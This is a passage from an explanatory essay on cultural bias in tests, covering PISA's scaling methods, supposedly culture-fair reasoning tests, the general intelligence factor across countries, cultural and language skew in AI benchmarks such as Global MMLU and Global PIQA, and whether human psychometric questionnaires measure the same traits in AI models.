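Differences in language and curriculum can also bias comparisons between countries. The OECD's PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, and governments use its rankings to justify school reforms. Until 2012, PISA used the Rasch model to place pupils on one scale even though they had answered different questions. The model assumes that a question is equally difficult in every country for pupils of equal ability.

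Kreiner and Christensen (2013), in *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness*, re-examined the 2006 PISA reading results and found very strong evidence of differential item functioning (DIF). They concluded that the data didn't support the OECD's claim that its rankings were robust. *Is Pisa fundamentally flawed?* (2013), in the British education magazine TES, reports that Denmark could rank anywhere from 5th to 37th and Japan from 8th to 40th, depending on which questions they used. Kreiner said he couldn't find even two questions that worked exactly the same way in different countries.

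Andreas Schleicher, then the OECD's deputy director for education, replied in TES's *Attacks on Pisa are entirely unjustified* (2013) that such differences were to be expected. Countries emphasise different topics, so pupils who have studied more algebra will do relatively well on algebra questions. A test without these differences could cover only what every school teaches in the same way. He also objected that Kreiner and Christensen had used only one of PISA's 13 test booklets, with as few as 250 pupils in some countries.

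In *Pisa protestations ring hollow*, Kreiner (2013) answered that Schleicher had effectively conceded the point. If questions are bound to vary in difficulty between countries, a model that assumes they don't is wrong. But a wrong model may still produce roughly correct rankings. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the statistician David Spiegelhalter agreed with Kreiner that the size of the effect was unknown.

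Rankings based on a few questions will vary more than rankings based on the whole test, as the OECD argued. If each question is typically 0.4 units too hard or too easy in a given country, and these errors are random, some of them cancel out. The average error is then about 0.15 units over 7 questions and 0.08 over 28. Using more questions doesn't help if most of them are too hard for the same country.

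The OECD changed PISA's method in 2015. The *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (OECD, 2017) cites Kreiner and Christensen among the researchers who had raised concerns about the earlier Rasch model. The new model allows answers to some questions to depend more strongly on ability than answers to others. If a question works differently in one country or language, PISA can also estimate separate values for it there. The question still helps to measure that country's pupils, but no longer helps to compare them with pupils elsewhere. This approach relies on partial invariance, which means that only the questions that appear to work alike are used for the comparison.

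In 2018, more than 85% of the reading questions used the common international values in 58 of 79 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?*. The share was lower in several Asian countries, and in Jordan 40% of the questions needed separate values or had to be dropped. Viet Nam's results were so unusual that the OECD decided it couldn't validly compare them with other countries'. Vietnamese pupils did unexpectedly well on multiple-choice questions, and the OECD thought the most plausible explanation was coaching for PISA-like questions.

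The OECD also calculated how much each country could gain if PISA used only the two-thirds of the science questions that suited it best. The gains were small compared with the differences between countries. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA fundamentally flawed because of the scaling methodology used?* (2019) found similar stability in the 2015 results. Changing the weights or difficulty of the questions, or leaving out questions that pupils hadn't reached, mostly produced country averages that correlated at about 0.99 with the originals.

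Even with a correlation of 0.99, some countries can change rank. If countries' averages have a standard deviation of 25 points, a country's two results will typically differ by about 3.5 points, which is enough to reorder countries with similar scores. PISA is therefore better at separating high-scoring countries from low-scoring ones than at ranking countries with similar scores.

The new method's results also depend on the threshold analysts use to decide that a question works differently between groups. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PISA lowered its threshold on a measure of misfit from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022 without clearly explaining why. The paper's simulations show that the method can miss some DIF completely. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that needs neither a threshold nor anchor questions chosen in advance,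 and use it to rank 37 OECD countries. It assumes that most questions have no DIF in most countries, which is reasonable for a test that experts have reviewed for cultural fairness. But if bias made most of the questions harder for one country by the same amount, this method would also measure that bias as lower ability.

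## Is any test of reasoning free of culture?

Statistics can miss a bias that affects every question, so psychologists have also tried to write questions that require no cultural knowledge. They started by removing words. During the First World War, the United States Army gave a wordless test, Army Beta, to recruits who couldn't read English. In one part, recruits had to draw what was missing from a picture, such as the net on a tennis court or the horn of a phonograph. That was easy only for people who had seen a tennis court or a phonograph, so later designers also removed familiar objects and used only lines, dots and simple shapes.

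The British psychologist John Raven published the best-known test of this kind, Raven's Progressive Matrices, in 1938. Each item is a set of patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it. In 1949 Raymond Cattell published a "Culture Free Intelligence Test", later called the Culture Fair Intelligence Test. In the versions for older children and adults, people continue a series of drawings, find the drawing that differs from the rest, complete a matrix, and find the design that meets a condition, such as having a spot inside the circle but outside the square.

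Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which people build up through experience and schooling. He reasoned that scores should mostly reflect fluid intelligence if nobody has learned the answers and everyone can recognise the shapes. The especially large rise in scores on Raven's Matrices between generations is one reason to doubt this, because upbringing had changed much more than genes.

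### Solving one matrix

Here is an invented item in the style of Raven's. A real one would show drawings and several possible answers.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Circle, 1 dot | Square, 2 dots | Triangle, 3 dots |
| Middle row | Square, 1 dot | Triangle, 2 dots | Circle, 3 dots |
| Bottom row | Triangle, 1 dot | Circle, 2 dots | ? |

The number of dots rises from one to three across each row, so the missing piece has three dots. Each row also contains one circle, one square and one triangle. The bottom row lacks a square, so the answer is a square with three dots.

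Solving the item requires several habits but no factual knowledge. In *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, Gonthier (2022) divides the process of solving such items into seven steps and argues that culture can affect each one. The table applies his steps to the invented item.

| Step | In this item | How culture could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look over the cells in order | Go along each row from left to right | Readers of Arabic or Hebrew tend to start on the right |
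| 2. Split each cell into parts | Separate the outline from the dots | Someone may see a dotted circle as a single design |
| 3. Note each part's features | Remember "square, two dots" | A shape without a name is harder to remember |
| 4. Match parts in neighbouring cells | Match dots with dots and outlines with outlines | Someone may sort shapes into different categories |
| 5. Compare the matched parts | Notice that two dots have become three | Someone who pays little attention to exact numbers may see no change |
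| 6. Work out the rules | Add one dot each time and use each outline once per row | Someone may not see a row as a sequence |
| 7. Build and choose the answer | Pick the square with three dots | An eye-catching wrong answer may attract attention |

Reading direction affects some items. Test designers often make the third column the sum of the first two, so a person who reads from right to left sees the total before the parts. Some testers in Arabic-speaking countries have printed the items in mirror image to avoid this.

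Language matters even though the test has no words, because people solve matrices partly by naming what they see. The psychologist S. H. Irvine filmed children in Central Africa working on Raven's matrices and saw many of them talking to themselves, most often in a mixture of English and their own language. The Himba language of Namibia had no words for circles, squares or triangles when researchers studied it. The Kpelle of Liberia had a word for "circle", but also used it for pots, frogs and turtles. Gonthier cites evidence that people who have no names for regular shapes find them no easier to learn than irregular ones.

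Some languages also have no words for left and right. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, in Australia, would say that a dot is north of a square, and would have to change the description if someone turned the page. This may make a matrix harder to remember, but the same habit gives them such a good sense of direction that they can point accurately to places hundreds of kilometres away, even from a closed room.

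People may also disagree about what counts as a correct copy. In block-design tests, test-takers arrange coloured cubes to reproduce a printed pattern. Waodani adults in Ecuador chose colours freely and often rotated the pattern, and some said the result was "the same" as the original. Ugandan student nurses and technical students performed much like English students on verbal tests but had considerable difficulty with the blocks, so the test without words was less fair to them than the verbal ones.

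The opposite can happen when language is the main obstacle. In *On the meaning of cross-cultural differences in simple cognitive measures*, van de Vijver (2008) describes a 1993 study of children in the Netherlands in which immigrants were further behind on the verbal part of a Wechsler test than on the non-verbal part. Removing words from a test therefore helps some groups and not others.

Gonthier shows that culture could affect every step, but he acknowledges that nobody has measured how much each effect changes a person's score. Many of his examples come from small, decades-old studies of remote groups. He expects smaller effects between ethnic groups that share a country and a language, since nearly all their children have seen comic strips and know what a triangle is. Many populations average lower on Raven's than Western ones do. Some researchers have assumed that the test is culture-fair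 and attributed this gap to genes. Gonthier's review removes the basis for that assumption, but it doesn't show how much of the gap culture explains.

### When familiar materials decide the result

Experiments can go further than Gonthier's review by changing the materials while keeping the task the same. In 1979 Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English children to copy patterns in several materials. The English children did better with pencil and paper, while the Zambian children did better with wire, which they often used to make toys. Neither group did better with clay. If the Zambian children had been worse at seeing or reproducing patterns in general, they should have done worse with every material. Had Serpell used only drawing or only wire, his choice of material would have determined which group seemed better at copying patterns.

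Familiarity can also raise a group's scores above the Western average. Gonthier cites a study in which Maori men scored almost one standard deviation higher than Western men on a block-design test. He suggests that they were used to similar patterns in *tukutuku*, the woven panels of Maori meeting houses.

Another approach is to let people practise. Van de Vijver gave five reaction-time tests to 35 pupils in Zimbabwe and 35 in the Netherlands on four school days, after a day of practice. In the simplest test, pupils pressed a button when a square turned black. In one of the harder tests, they saw two matching pairs of patterned squares and a fifth that matched neither pair, and pressed the button for the fifth.

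The groups were about equally fast on the simplest test, but the Dutch pupils were much faster on the three hardest. Their lead shrank with practice. On the odd-one-out test, van de Vijver's fitted curves imply a gap of about 0.9 seconds in the first of eight rounds and 0.4 in the last. At least half of the initial gap therefore came from something a few days of practice could change. The rest might also have come from unfamiliarity, or from a lasting difference in speed.

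Van de Vijver also found that socioeconomic status and memory for digits could statistically account for the differences. But almost all the Dutch pupils came from better-off homes than almost all the Zimbabwean pupils, so this analysis can hardly separate wealth from other differences between the two countries. Arthur Jensen, who defended IQ tests against charges of bias, found that practice did not shrink the gap between Black and white Americans on similar tests. Van de Vijver suggests that practice matters more when the groups' cultures and living standards are further apart.

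The results for Raven's matrices are mixed. Researchers gave the test three times to 11- and 12-year-olds in France and Congo. With no time limit, both groups improved by about the same amount. With a time limit, the Congolese pupils improved more between the second and third sessions. In an older study of illiterate Congolese mine workers, Raven's scores predicted other results better after the men had taken the test repeatedly. This suggests that their first scores partly measured how well they understood the task.

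### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

Verbal reasoning depends on conventions too. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed people in Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan, including villagers who couldn't read and people who had recently had some schooling. He gave them syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, he told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were.

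Many of the villagers wouldn't answer. One said he had seen only a black bear and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. The villagers did better on syllogisms about familiar subjects, and people with even a little schooling nearly always gave the expected answer.

The refusals didn't show that the villagers couldn't reason. Luria told one man that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp, then asked if cotton could grow there. The man said he didn't know England, but cotton would grow there if the land was good and wouldn't if it was damp and poor. He was reasoning about a place he had never seen, using his own knowledge of farming instead of Luria's statements. Schools train people to accept a stranger's statements for the sake of argument, so a test that marks this man wrong partly measures whether he has learned to do that.

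In Luria's comparison, the people with schooling were often younger and active on the new collective farms, so schooling wasn't the only difference between the groups. The Soviet government was also forcing peasants to give up their land at the time, and villagers may have been cautious about what they told educated visitors. But later researchers found similar patterns elsewhere. *Developing an Open Multi-Domain Assessment Battery Using Laboratory Tasks for Children* (Coffey and Spelke, 2026) cites studies from Senegal and Liberia in which people with less schooling generalised or reasoned in ways that a standard test could mark wrong.

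Schooling also seems to affect skills psychologists had considered universal. Executive function is the mental control people use to hold instructions in mind, resist distraction and switch between rules. In *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave standard tests of it to children from societies with universal schooling and children from rural communities without schools. They found profound differences, some in kind and not just in degree. *Taking a second look at executive function* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that the study covered Britain, Bolivia and the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola, and that within Kunene, children with little or no schooling also differed from those who went to school. Nobody assigned these children to school at random, so their families may have differed in other ways.

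### A general factor in 31 countries

There is also good evidence that reasoning tests measure something real outside the West. In Western countries, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single underlying variable called the general factor, or *g*, which accounts for much of what the tests have in common. Some psychologists identify it with general intelligence. If *g* were a product of Western culture, it should be weak or absent elsewhere.

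Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, looked for a general factor of intelligence (*g*) in data that other researchers had already collected. RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025) gives the totals as 97 samples and 50,103 people from Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. A general factor appeared in 94 of the 97 samples. In 71 samples, the first analysis produced a single factor. The other 26 produced several, but in 23 of those, the factors were related closely enough for a second analysis to reduce them to one.

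The factor was also about as strong as in Western samples, accounting on average for almost half of the variation in scores (Fradera, 2018, *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal*). Some of the data came from researchers who doubted that *g* existed or mattered, so they are unlikely to have chosen their tests to produce it. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports the same pattern among 217 adults in Ecuador. They took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

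It is therefore hard to argue that these tests produce meaningless scores outside the West. But Fradera points out that finding one factor in every sample doesn't prove that it is the same factor each time. Schooling could produce part of the factor. Suppose half the people in a sample went to school, and schooling adds 10 points to their score on every test. Suppose also that within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 and the tests are uncorrelated. In the whole sample, every pair of tests would still have a correlation of 0.2, because the people who went to school do better on all of them.

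### Why a shared pattern doesn't make averages comparable

Even if the general factor is the same everywhere, countries' average scores may not be comparable. Suppose unfamiliar shapes lower everyone's score on a matrix test by eight points in one country. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the test's correlations with other tests don't change, and neither does the general factor. But the average drops. If it drops from 50 to 42, an AI system that scores 45 goes from below the human average to above it.

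Warne and Burningham write that their results can't be used to compare levels of ability between societies. Researchers would first have to establish measurement invariance. In notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2019), Warne calls this passage "absolutely essential" to understanding the article.

Some tests pass this stricter check across countries. *Cross-National Generalizability of WISC-V and CHC Broad Ability Constructs* (Wilson, Bowden and colleagues, 2023) compared the French, Spanish and American versions of the Wechsler test for children, using nationally representative samples of 1,049, 1,008 and 2,200 children aged 6 to 16, though the American sample covered only English speakers. The study found strict invariance, meaning the subtests had the same relation to the underlying abilities, the same difficulty and the same amount of unexplained variation in all three countries.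 Some of the researchers worked for Pearson, which publishes the test, but the result is plausible for three rich countries where nearly every child goes to school.

Tests don't always measure ability in the same way across countries, even within Europe. *Measurement invariance of a general cognitive performance measure* reports that an overall score from a survey of older people in 27 European countries and Israel failed a check for this, and advises researchers not to use the score to compare countries. Wilson and colleagues also cite a study of adults in Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa. The same tests grouped together in all three countries, but their relation to the underlying abilities differed, so the countries' averages weren't comparable.

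Researchers therefore need to check invariance for each test and each set of countries. Psychologists have largely given up the idea of a culture-free test, because people can only show their ability through some medium, such as words, pictures or buttons. Jensen proposed the more modest term "culture-reduced", and van de Vijver applies it to simple reaction-time tests. A test can be culture-reduced for French and Spanish children but not for children who have never been to school.

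### Puzzles that need only "core knowledge"

The ARC-AGI puzzles, in which people work out how one coloured grid turns into another, are a recent attempt to avoid relying on learned knowledge. François Chollet, who created them, drew on the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's research into "core knowledge", which humans are born with or develop very early. *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* lists the three kinds that the puzzles assume: knowledge of objects, of small numbers and comparisons such as "larger than", and of basic geometry such as lines and symmetry. ARC Prize's page *ARC-AGI* presents this restriction as a way to make the comparison between humans and machines fair.

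There is good evidence that some of this knowledge is widespread. Coffey and Spelke cite studies of remote communities whose members had little or no schooling. Adults there could judge which of two large sets was bigger, even when their language had few number words, and people who had never studied geometry could recognise basic geometric properties.

Coffey and Spelke also tested 1,435 children in Ghana with tasks adapted from laboratory research. They checked whether each child's results on related tasks agreed and whether early results predicted later ones. The number and spatial tasks did well on these checks, but the tasks about how objects behave, one of the three kinds of knowledge that ARC assumes, did badly. Those tasks may just have been poor measures, since a child can understand objects and still be confused by a test about them.

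Solving an ARC puzzle may require more than core knowledge. The test-taker also has to see two grids as "before" and "after", assume that one hidden rule explains every example, and get every square of the answer right. Gonthier reviews evidence that people have to learn to read a row of pictures as a sequence, and that the importance placed on exact quantities varies between cultures. Some languages use one word for blue and green, which could make a rule about those two colours harder to notice or remember.

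No published study appears to have given ARC puzzles to people who never went to school or who live outside industrial societies. The human results come mainly from online workers and from members of the public tested in the United States. These people can solve the puzzles without special training, but nearly all of them had spent years at school, so the results can't show that they used only core knowledge.

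Such people might do well. When the psychologist Gustav Jahoda gave Raven's matrices to teenagers in Ghana, their scores came fairly close to those of an English sample, though only after considerable practice with the test. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* cites research in which local materials narrowed the gap between Western and non-Western participants. A proper study of ARC could present the puzzles in local materials, such as coloured beads on a board, and give a randomly chosen half of the participants several days of practice with other puzzles first.

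If practice or familiar materials greatly raised scores, that would mean the puzzles require more than core knowledge. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because a few days of practice can't replace years of schooling. Gonthier also warns that a thoroughly adapted test may no longer be comparable with the original. Researchers would then need to give the AI the adapted version too.

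## Do AI benchmarks favour some languages and cultures?

Researchers wrote most of the best-known AI benchmarks in English, and developers often translate them to test other languages. A question may assume local knowledge, such as how American courts work, which a reader in Nairobi may not have, however good the translation is. The translation may also make the question easier or harder, for example by using the same word for two answers that have different names in English. Better translators can reduce these changes in difficulty.

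### American questions in a general exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) checked it for cultural bias. They took 50 questions from each subject, or 2,850 in all, and asked 200 annotators whether answering them required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. At least three people reviewed each question, and it was labelled as requiring one of these kinds of knowledge if at least half of them said it did.

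By this rule, 792 questions, or 28%, were "culturally sensitive". The share was 68% in the humanities and at most about 3% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Among questions linked to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe, which add up to the study's headline figure of 84.9%. But questions about North America or Europe alone made up at most about 16% of the whole sample, because fewer than a fifth of the sampled questions required regional knowledge. Among questions linked to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture.

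A culturally sensitive question isn't necessarily unfair. Annotators gave this label to every sampled question on world religions, and a question about American law belongs in a test of American law. Such questions become a problem when developers present the average score across all 57 subjects as a measure of general knowledge. They are also a problem when developers use a translated test to measure how well a model serves another country, because an American history exam translated into Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, still tests American history.

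The choice of questions also affected how models ranked. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then on the culturally sensitive and culture-neutral questions separately. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the culture-neutral questions, moving 3.7 places in total, while 5.7 changed rank on the culturally sensitive ones, moving 7.3 places in total.

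Culture doesn't explain all of this difference. The culture-neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will tend to resemble the overall ranking. Even a random split into groups of these sizes would typically leave scores on the smaller group about 2.6 times as far from the overall scores as those on the larger group. The subjects differ too, since more than half of the culturally sensitive questions come from the humanities. A shorter version of the benchmark, with 200 questions of each kind, removes the difference in size, and Singh and colleagues still found less stable rankings on the culturally sensitive half.

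The culturally sensitive questions were not consistently harder for AI either. In the full version, large models with downloadable weights averaged 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the others, probably because the models were better at humanities than at science and medicine. In the shorter version, models did slightly worse on the culturally sensitive questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are outdated, but the audit of the questions still applies wherever developers use MMLU.

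### When translation changes the question

*Global PIQA* (2025), a benchmark of everyday reasoning built by more than 350 researchers, illustrates the translation problem. One part has 103 questions written in English and translated into 131 language varieties, including dialects and alternative scripts. The researchers avoided local foods and customs, then had native speakers correct every translation. They still had to drop a question about melting and dissolving sugar, because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. If both words were among the possible answers, speakers of those varieties would have to guess even if they understood the difference.

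Two questions about compass directions had to be removed from the version in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, because it has no words for north, south, east or west. Urhobo, another Nigerian language, has words for only three colours, so its translator adapted "blue" and "yellow" from English. Such changes can produce differential item functioning (DIF) between speakers of different languages.

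Machine translation adds its own errors, but they don't always lower scores. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared human and machine translations of the same questions for 11 models. Machine translation lowered every model's average score, by between 2% and 34% of the original. But Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine-translated Yoruba than on human-translated Yoruba. They suggest that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. Native speakers would presumably find the machine version harder to read, so using it to compare AI with humans could raise the AI's score and lower theirs.

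MultiLoKo also directly compares translated and local questions. Native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about topics well known locally, and translators put the English set into the other 30. For some languages, a model's scores on the two sets differed by as much as 22 points. Scores were higher on local questions in some languages and on translated questions in others, so the differences nearly cancelled out across languages. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model tested, the average difference was 0.4 points.

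The ranking of the models also stayed the same. A translated benchmark may therefore be good enough for choosing between two models but still give a very inaccurate measure of how well either one serves a particular country.

### Questions from local exams and daily life

Other benchmarks start with local material. *INCLUDE* (2024) takes its questions from local exams in 44 languages. *BLEnD* (2024) asks about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages. It treats North and South Korea separately because daily life differs so much between them, although both use Korean. A translated benchmark with a single Korean version would miss those differences.

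*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions on matters such as food and greetings in 45 regions, each checked by five people. Humans scored 92.4%, while the leading models of 2024 scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on the benchmark's hard version. The researchers drew on red-teaming, the practice of probing a system for failures, so the questions probably over-represent things that AI gets wrong. The gap would probably be smaller on randomly selected questions about daily life.

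Local questions are more relevant but harder to compare. *INCLUDE* acknowledges that exams vary in difficulty, even within one language. If a model scores 80% on Indonesian exams and 70% on Greek ones, the model may be weaker on Greek topics, or the Greek exams may be harder. Giving the exams to people in both countries would help to separate these explanations, provided the two groups were of similar ability.

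### The gap in current models

On translated school and university questions, the best models now do almost as well in Yoruba as in English. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed Yoruba scores for five Claude models, ranging from 46.1% to 78.9% of their English scores. The November 2026 version lists 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 87.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Both models score lowest in Yoruba out of the 15 languages. The newer figures come from Global-MMLU, the translated benchmark that Singh and colleagues released with their audit. Its Yoruba questions come from the same professional translation used for the older figures, so the two sets are roughly comparable.

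Models also do well on some local material. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Hacker News' *System Card*, a discussion of models Anthropic released in June, gives a score of 90.5% on INCLUDE. Models' low scores on local questions in 2024 no longer show how well the best systems perform.

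Anthropic's table of 15 languages leaves out those that AI serves worst. As of early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall on the translated part of *Global PIQA*, scored 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye. Each question has four options, so guessing would produce about 25%, and with only 101 questions in Ekpeye, the model could easily have scored 32% by luck. Newer models may do better.

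Writing in a language may also be harder for AI than choosing answers in it. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate texts through a series of languages. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, scored 93.0 in widely used languages and 79.4 in low-resource ones, which have little digital text to learn from. The next-best model scored 64.4 in the low-resource group.

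| Test | Model | Best-served | Worst-served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU in 15 languages, as a share of the English score | Claude Fable 5.2 | English, 100% | Yoruba, 98.5% |
| Same | Claude Haiku 5.5 | English, 100% | Yoruba, 87.0% |
| Translated everyday questions in 131 varieties | Gemini 3.1 Pro | English, 100% | Ekpeye, 32% |
| Same | GPT-5.4 | Peruvian Spanish, 99% | Ekpeye, 28% |
| Round-trip translation, averages for groups of languages | Gemini 3 Flash | Widely used languages, 93.0 | Low-resource languages, 79.4 |

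The gap is narrowing in translation as well. *M-GATE* (2026) compared models by release date and found that average translation quality in low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, compared with 0.85 in widely used languages. The best recent models scored about 0.74 in low-resource languages. Scores in widely used languages rose by only 0.03, partly because they were already near the top of the scale.

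### Which people do the models resemble?

Models may also absorb the attitudes of the people whose writing they learn from. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust, family and politics. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, roughly as many as the survey has for a typical country, and compared them on 262 variables with answers collected from 94,278 people in 65 nations between 2017 and 2022.

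GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 countries, the correlation between how closely GPT's answers matched a country's averages and that country's cultural distance from the United States was −0.70. GPT's answers therefore tended to be less like those of people in countries that differed more from the United States.

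The two measures behind the −0.70 correlation aren't fully independent, because other researchers had calculated the cultural distances from earlier rounds of the same survey. If GPT answers like an American, countries that differ from the United States on the survey will also tend to differ from GPT. But GPT's answers were also closer to those of people in countries that scored higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index (a correlation of 0.85), which doesn't use the survey.

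A second test looked at how people group things. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", someone can pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, or hair with shampoo because people use them together. People in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) tend to pair by category. GPT did too, and its answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

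Atari and colleagues also asked GPT to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working. People in less WEIRD societies more often describe themselves through family ties and social roles, so GPT's description of the average person reflected WEIRD societies.

None of these tests has correct answers, so they can show which people GPT resembled but not which people it outperformed. GPT also didn't exactly match any population. On two of the 20 main dimensions summarising the survey data, its answers lay outside the human range.

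Newer models still lean the same way but differ more from one another. In 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. According to the investor Tunguz, most models gave more secular and individualistic answers than most countries' populations, but their answers varied surprisingly widely. A model's behaviour can also vary with the language of the conversation. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude warmer in Hindi, more deferential in Arabic and more inclined to challenge people's assumptions in English and Russian. Researchers who score how closely AI resembles humans therefore need to name the model and the language as well as the people. Atari went further in an interview with IT Brief Australia, advising people who compare AI with humans to be "allergic to the term human".

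### Beating Americans, Kenyans and everyone at once

An AI system that outscores a sample of American adults on a test full of American history and law wouldn't necessarily outscore Kenyan or Indonesian adults on questions from their own schools and daily lives. Giving Kenyans the American test wouldn't show whether it could, because their low scores would partly reflect the choice of questions. The invented scores below show how an AI could do worse than people on questions about their own country and still know more overall than any of them.

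| Average score (invented data) | American questions | Kenyan questions | Indonesian questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 90 | 70 | 70 | 77 |
| American adults | 70 | 30 | 30 | 43 |
| Kenyan adults | 40 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Indonesian adults | 40 | 30 | 80 | 50 |

The AI beats all three groups on the full test and on the American questions, but Kenyans beat it on the Kenyan questions and Indonesians beat it on the Indonesian ones. On exam questions, the best current models may well beat most local adults too, since few people remember every school subject. A score of 90.5% on INCLUDE makes this plausible, but confirming it would require testing those adults on the same exams.

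People have a better chance on questions about everyday knowledge, such as those in the other part of *Global PIQA*. It has 100 local questions in each of 136 language varieties, with two options per question. Fifteen native speakers, each tested in their own language, averaged 95.1%. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the best model scored 72%, compared with 92% on the translated questions. The real drop is larger than 20 points, because guessing helps more with two options than with four. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't have the answer, it got about 89% of the translated questions right without guessing, but only 44% of the local ones.

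The 15 people tested included no Lingala speakers, and some of the local sets may be harder than others. But if Lingala speakers do about as well as the people tested, they beat the best model by more than 20 points.

Across all 136 varieties, however, probably nobody could match the best models, some of which average more than 90%. A person who scored 95% in three varieties and guessed in the rest would average 51%. Someone who scored 95% in 20 varieties, perhaps because many were related dialects, would still average only 57%. The models' breadth helps a translator or an international help desk, but not a Lingala speaker whose question the model gets wrong.

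## Does a human test measure the same thing in an AI?

Psychologists check for measurement invariance before they compare two groups' average scores, because a test may understate one group's ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers regularly skip this check when they compare people with AI systems.

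They argue that a test score has meaning only through a measurement model, which specifies how strongly each answer reflects the trait psychologists want to measure. Psychologists calibrate the test by fitting this model to answers from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. An AI system is outside that population, so the model may not hold for it, and its score might not reflect the same trait as it would in a person.

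Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat the AI's score as a measurement of the human trait without checking the model again. The error is to assume that an AI has a trait because a test for that trait produced a number. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

The argument doesn't show that AI systems lack intelligence or personality. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove language models have no personality. A test might measure the same thing in people and in AI, but researchers would have to show that it does.

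### One personality question in people and in GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues give an example from the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire that measures five personality traits. People rate how far they agree that they are "inventive", which is meant to indicate open-mindedness. A simplified model of their answers is:

answer = constant + loading × open-mindedness + everything else

The loading measures how strongly the trait affects the answer. On standardised scales, the squared loading is the share of variation in answers that the trait accounts for.

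In a sample of 470 people, the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation. Sühr and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, at a setting that lets its answers vary. The loading for GPT-4 was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for about 6%. All five traits together accounted for about 42% of the variation in people's answers and 18% in GPT-4's.

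A weakness of this comparison is that it sets differences between people against differences between runs of one model, GPT-4. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, their answers might also vary for reasons unrelated to personality, such as boredom. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. The alternative is to test many models, but researchers haven't agreed on what a representative sample would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a handful of originals.

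An AI can also match the human average on such a test without having the trait. Suppose a program answers "agree a little", worth 4 points out of 5, to every statement. Half the statements describe the opposite of the trait, so on those its answer counts as 2, and its average is 3. Human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample. The program would therefore score like a fairly average person, even though its answers don't depend on what the statements mean.

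Real models do something similar. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which three language models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite. Their answers also didn't group into the five traits the way people's answers do. The answers still scored well on a standard measure of whether a test's questions are consistent with one another, so a researcher who checked only that measure would have missed these problems.

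### When test scores don't match behaviour

A test could still be useful if its scores predicted what an AI does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and give advice on moral dilemmas.

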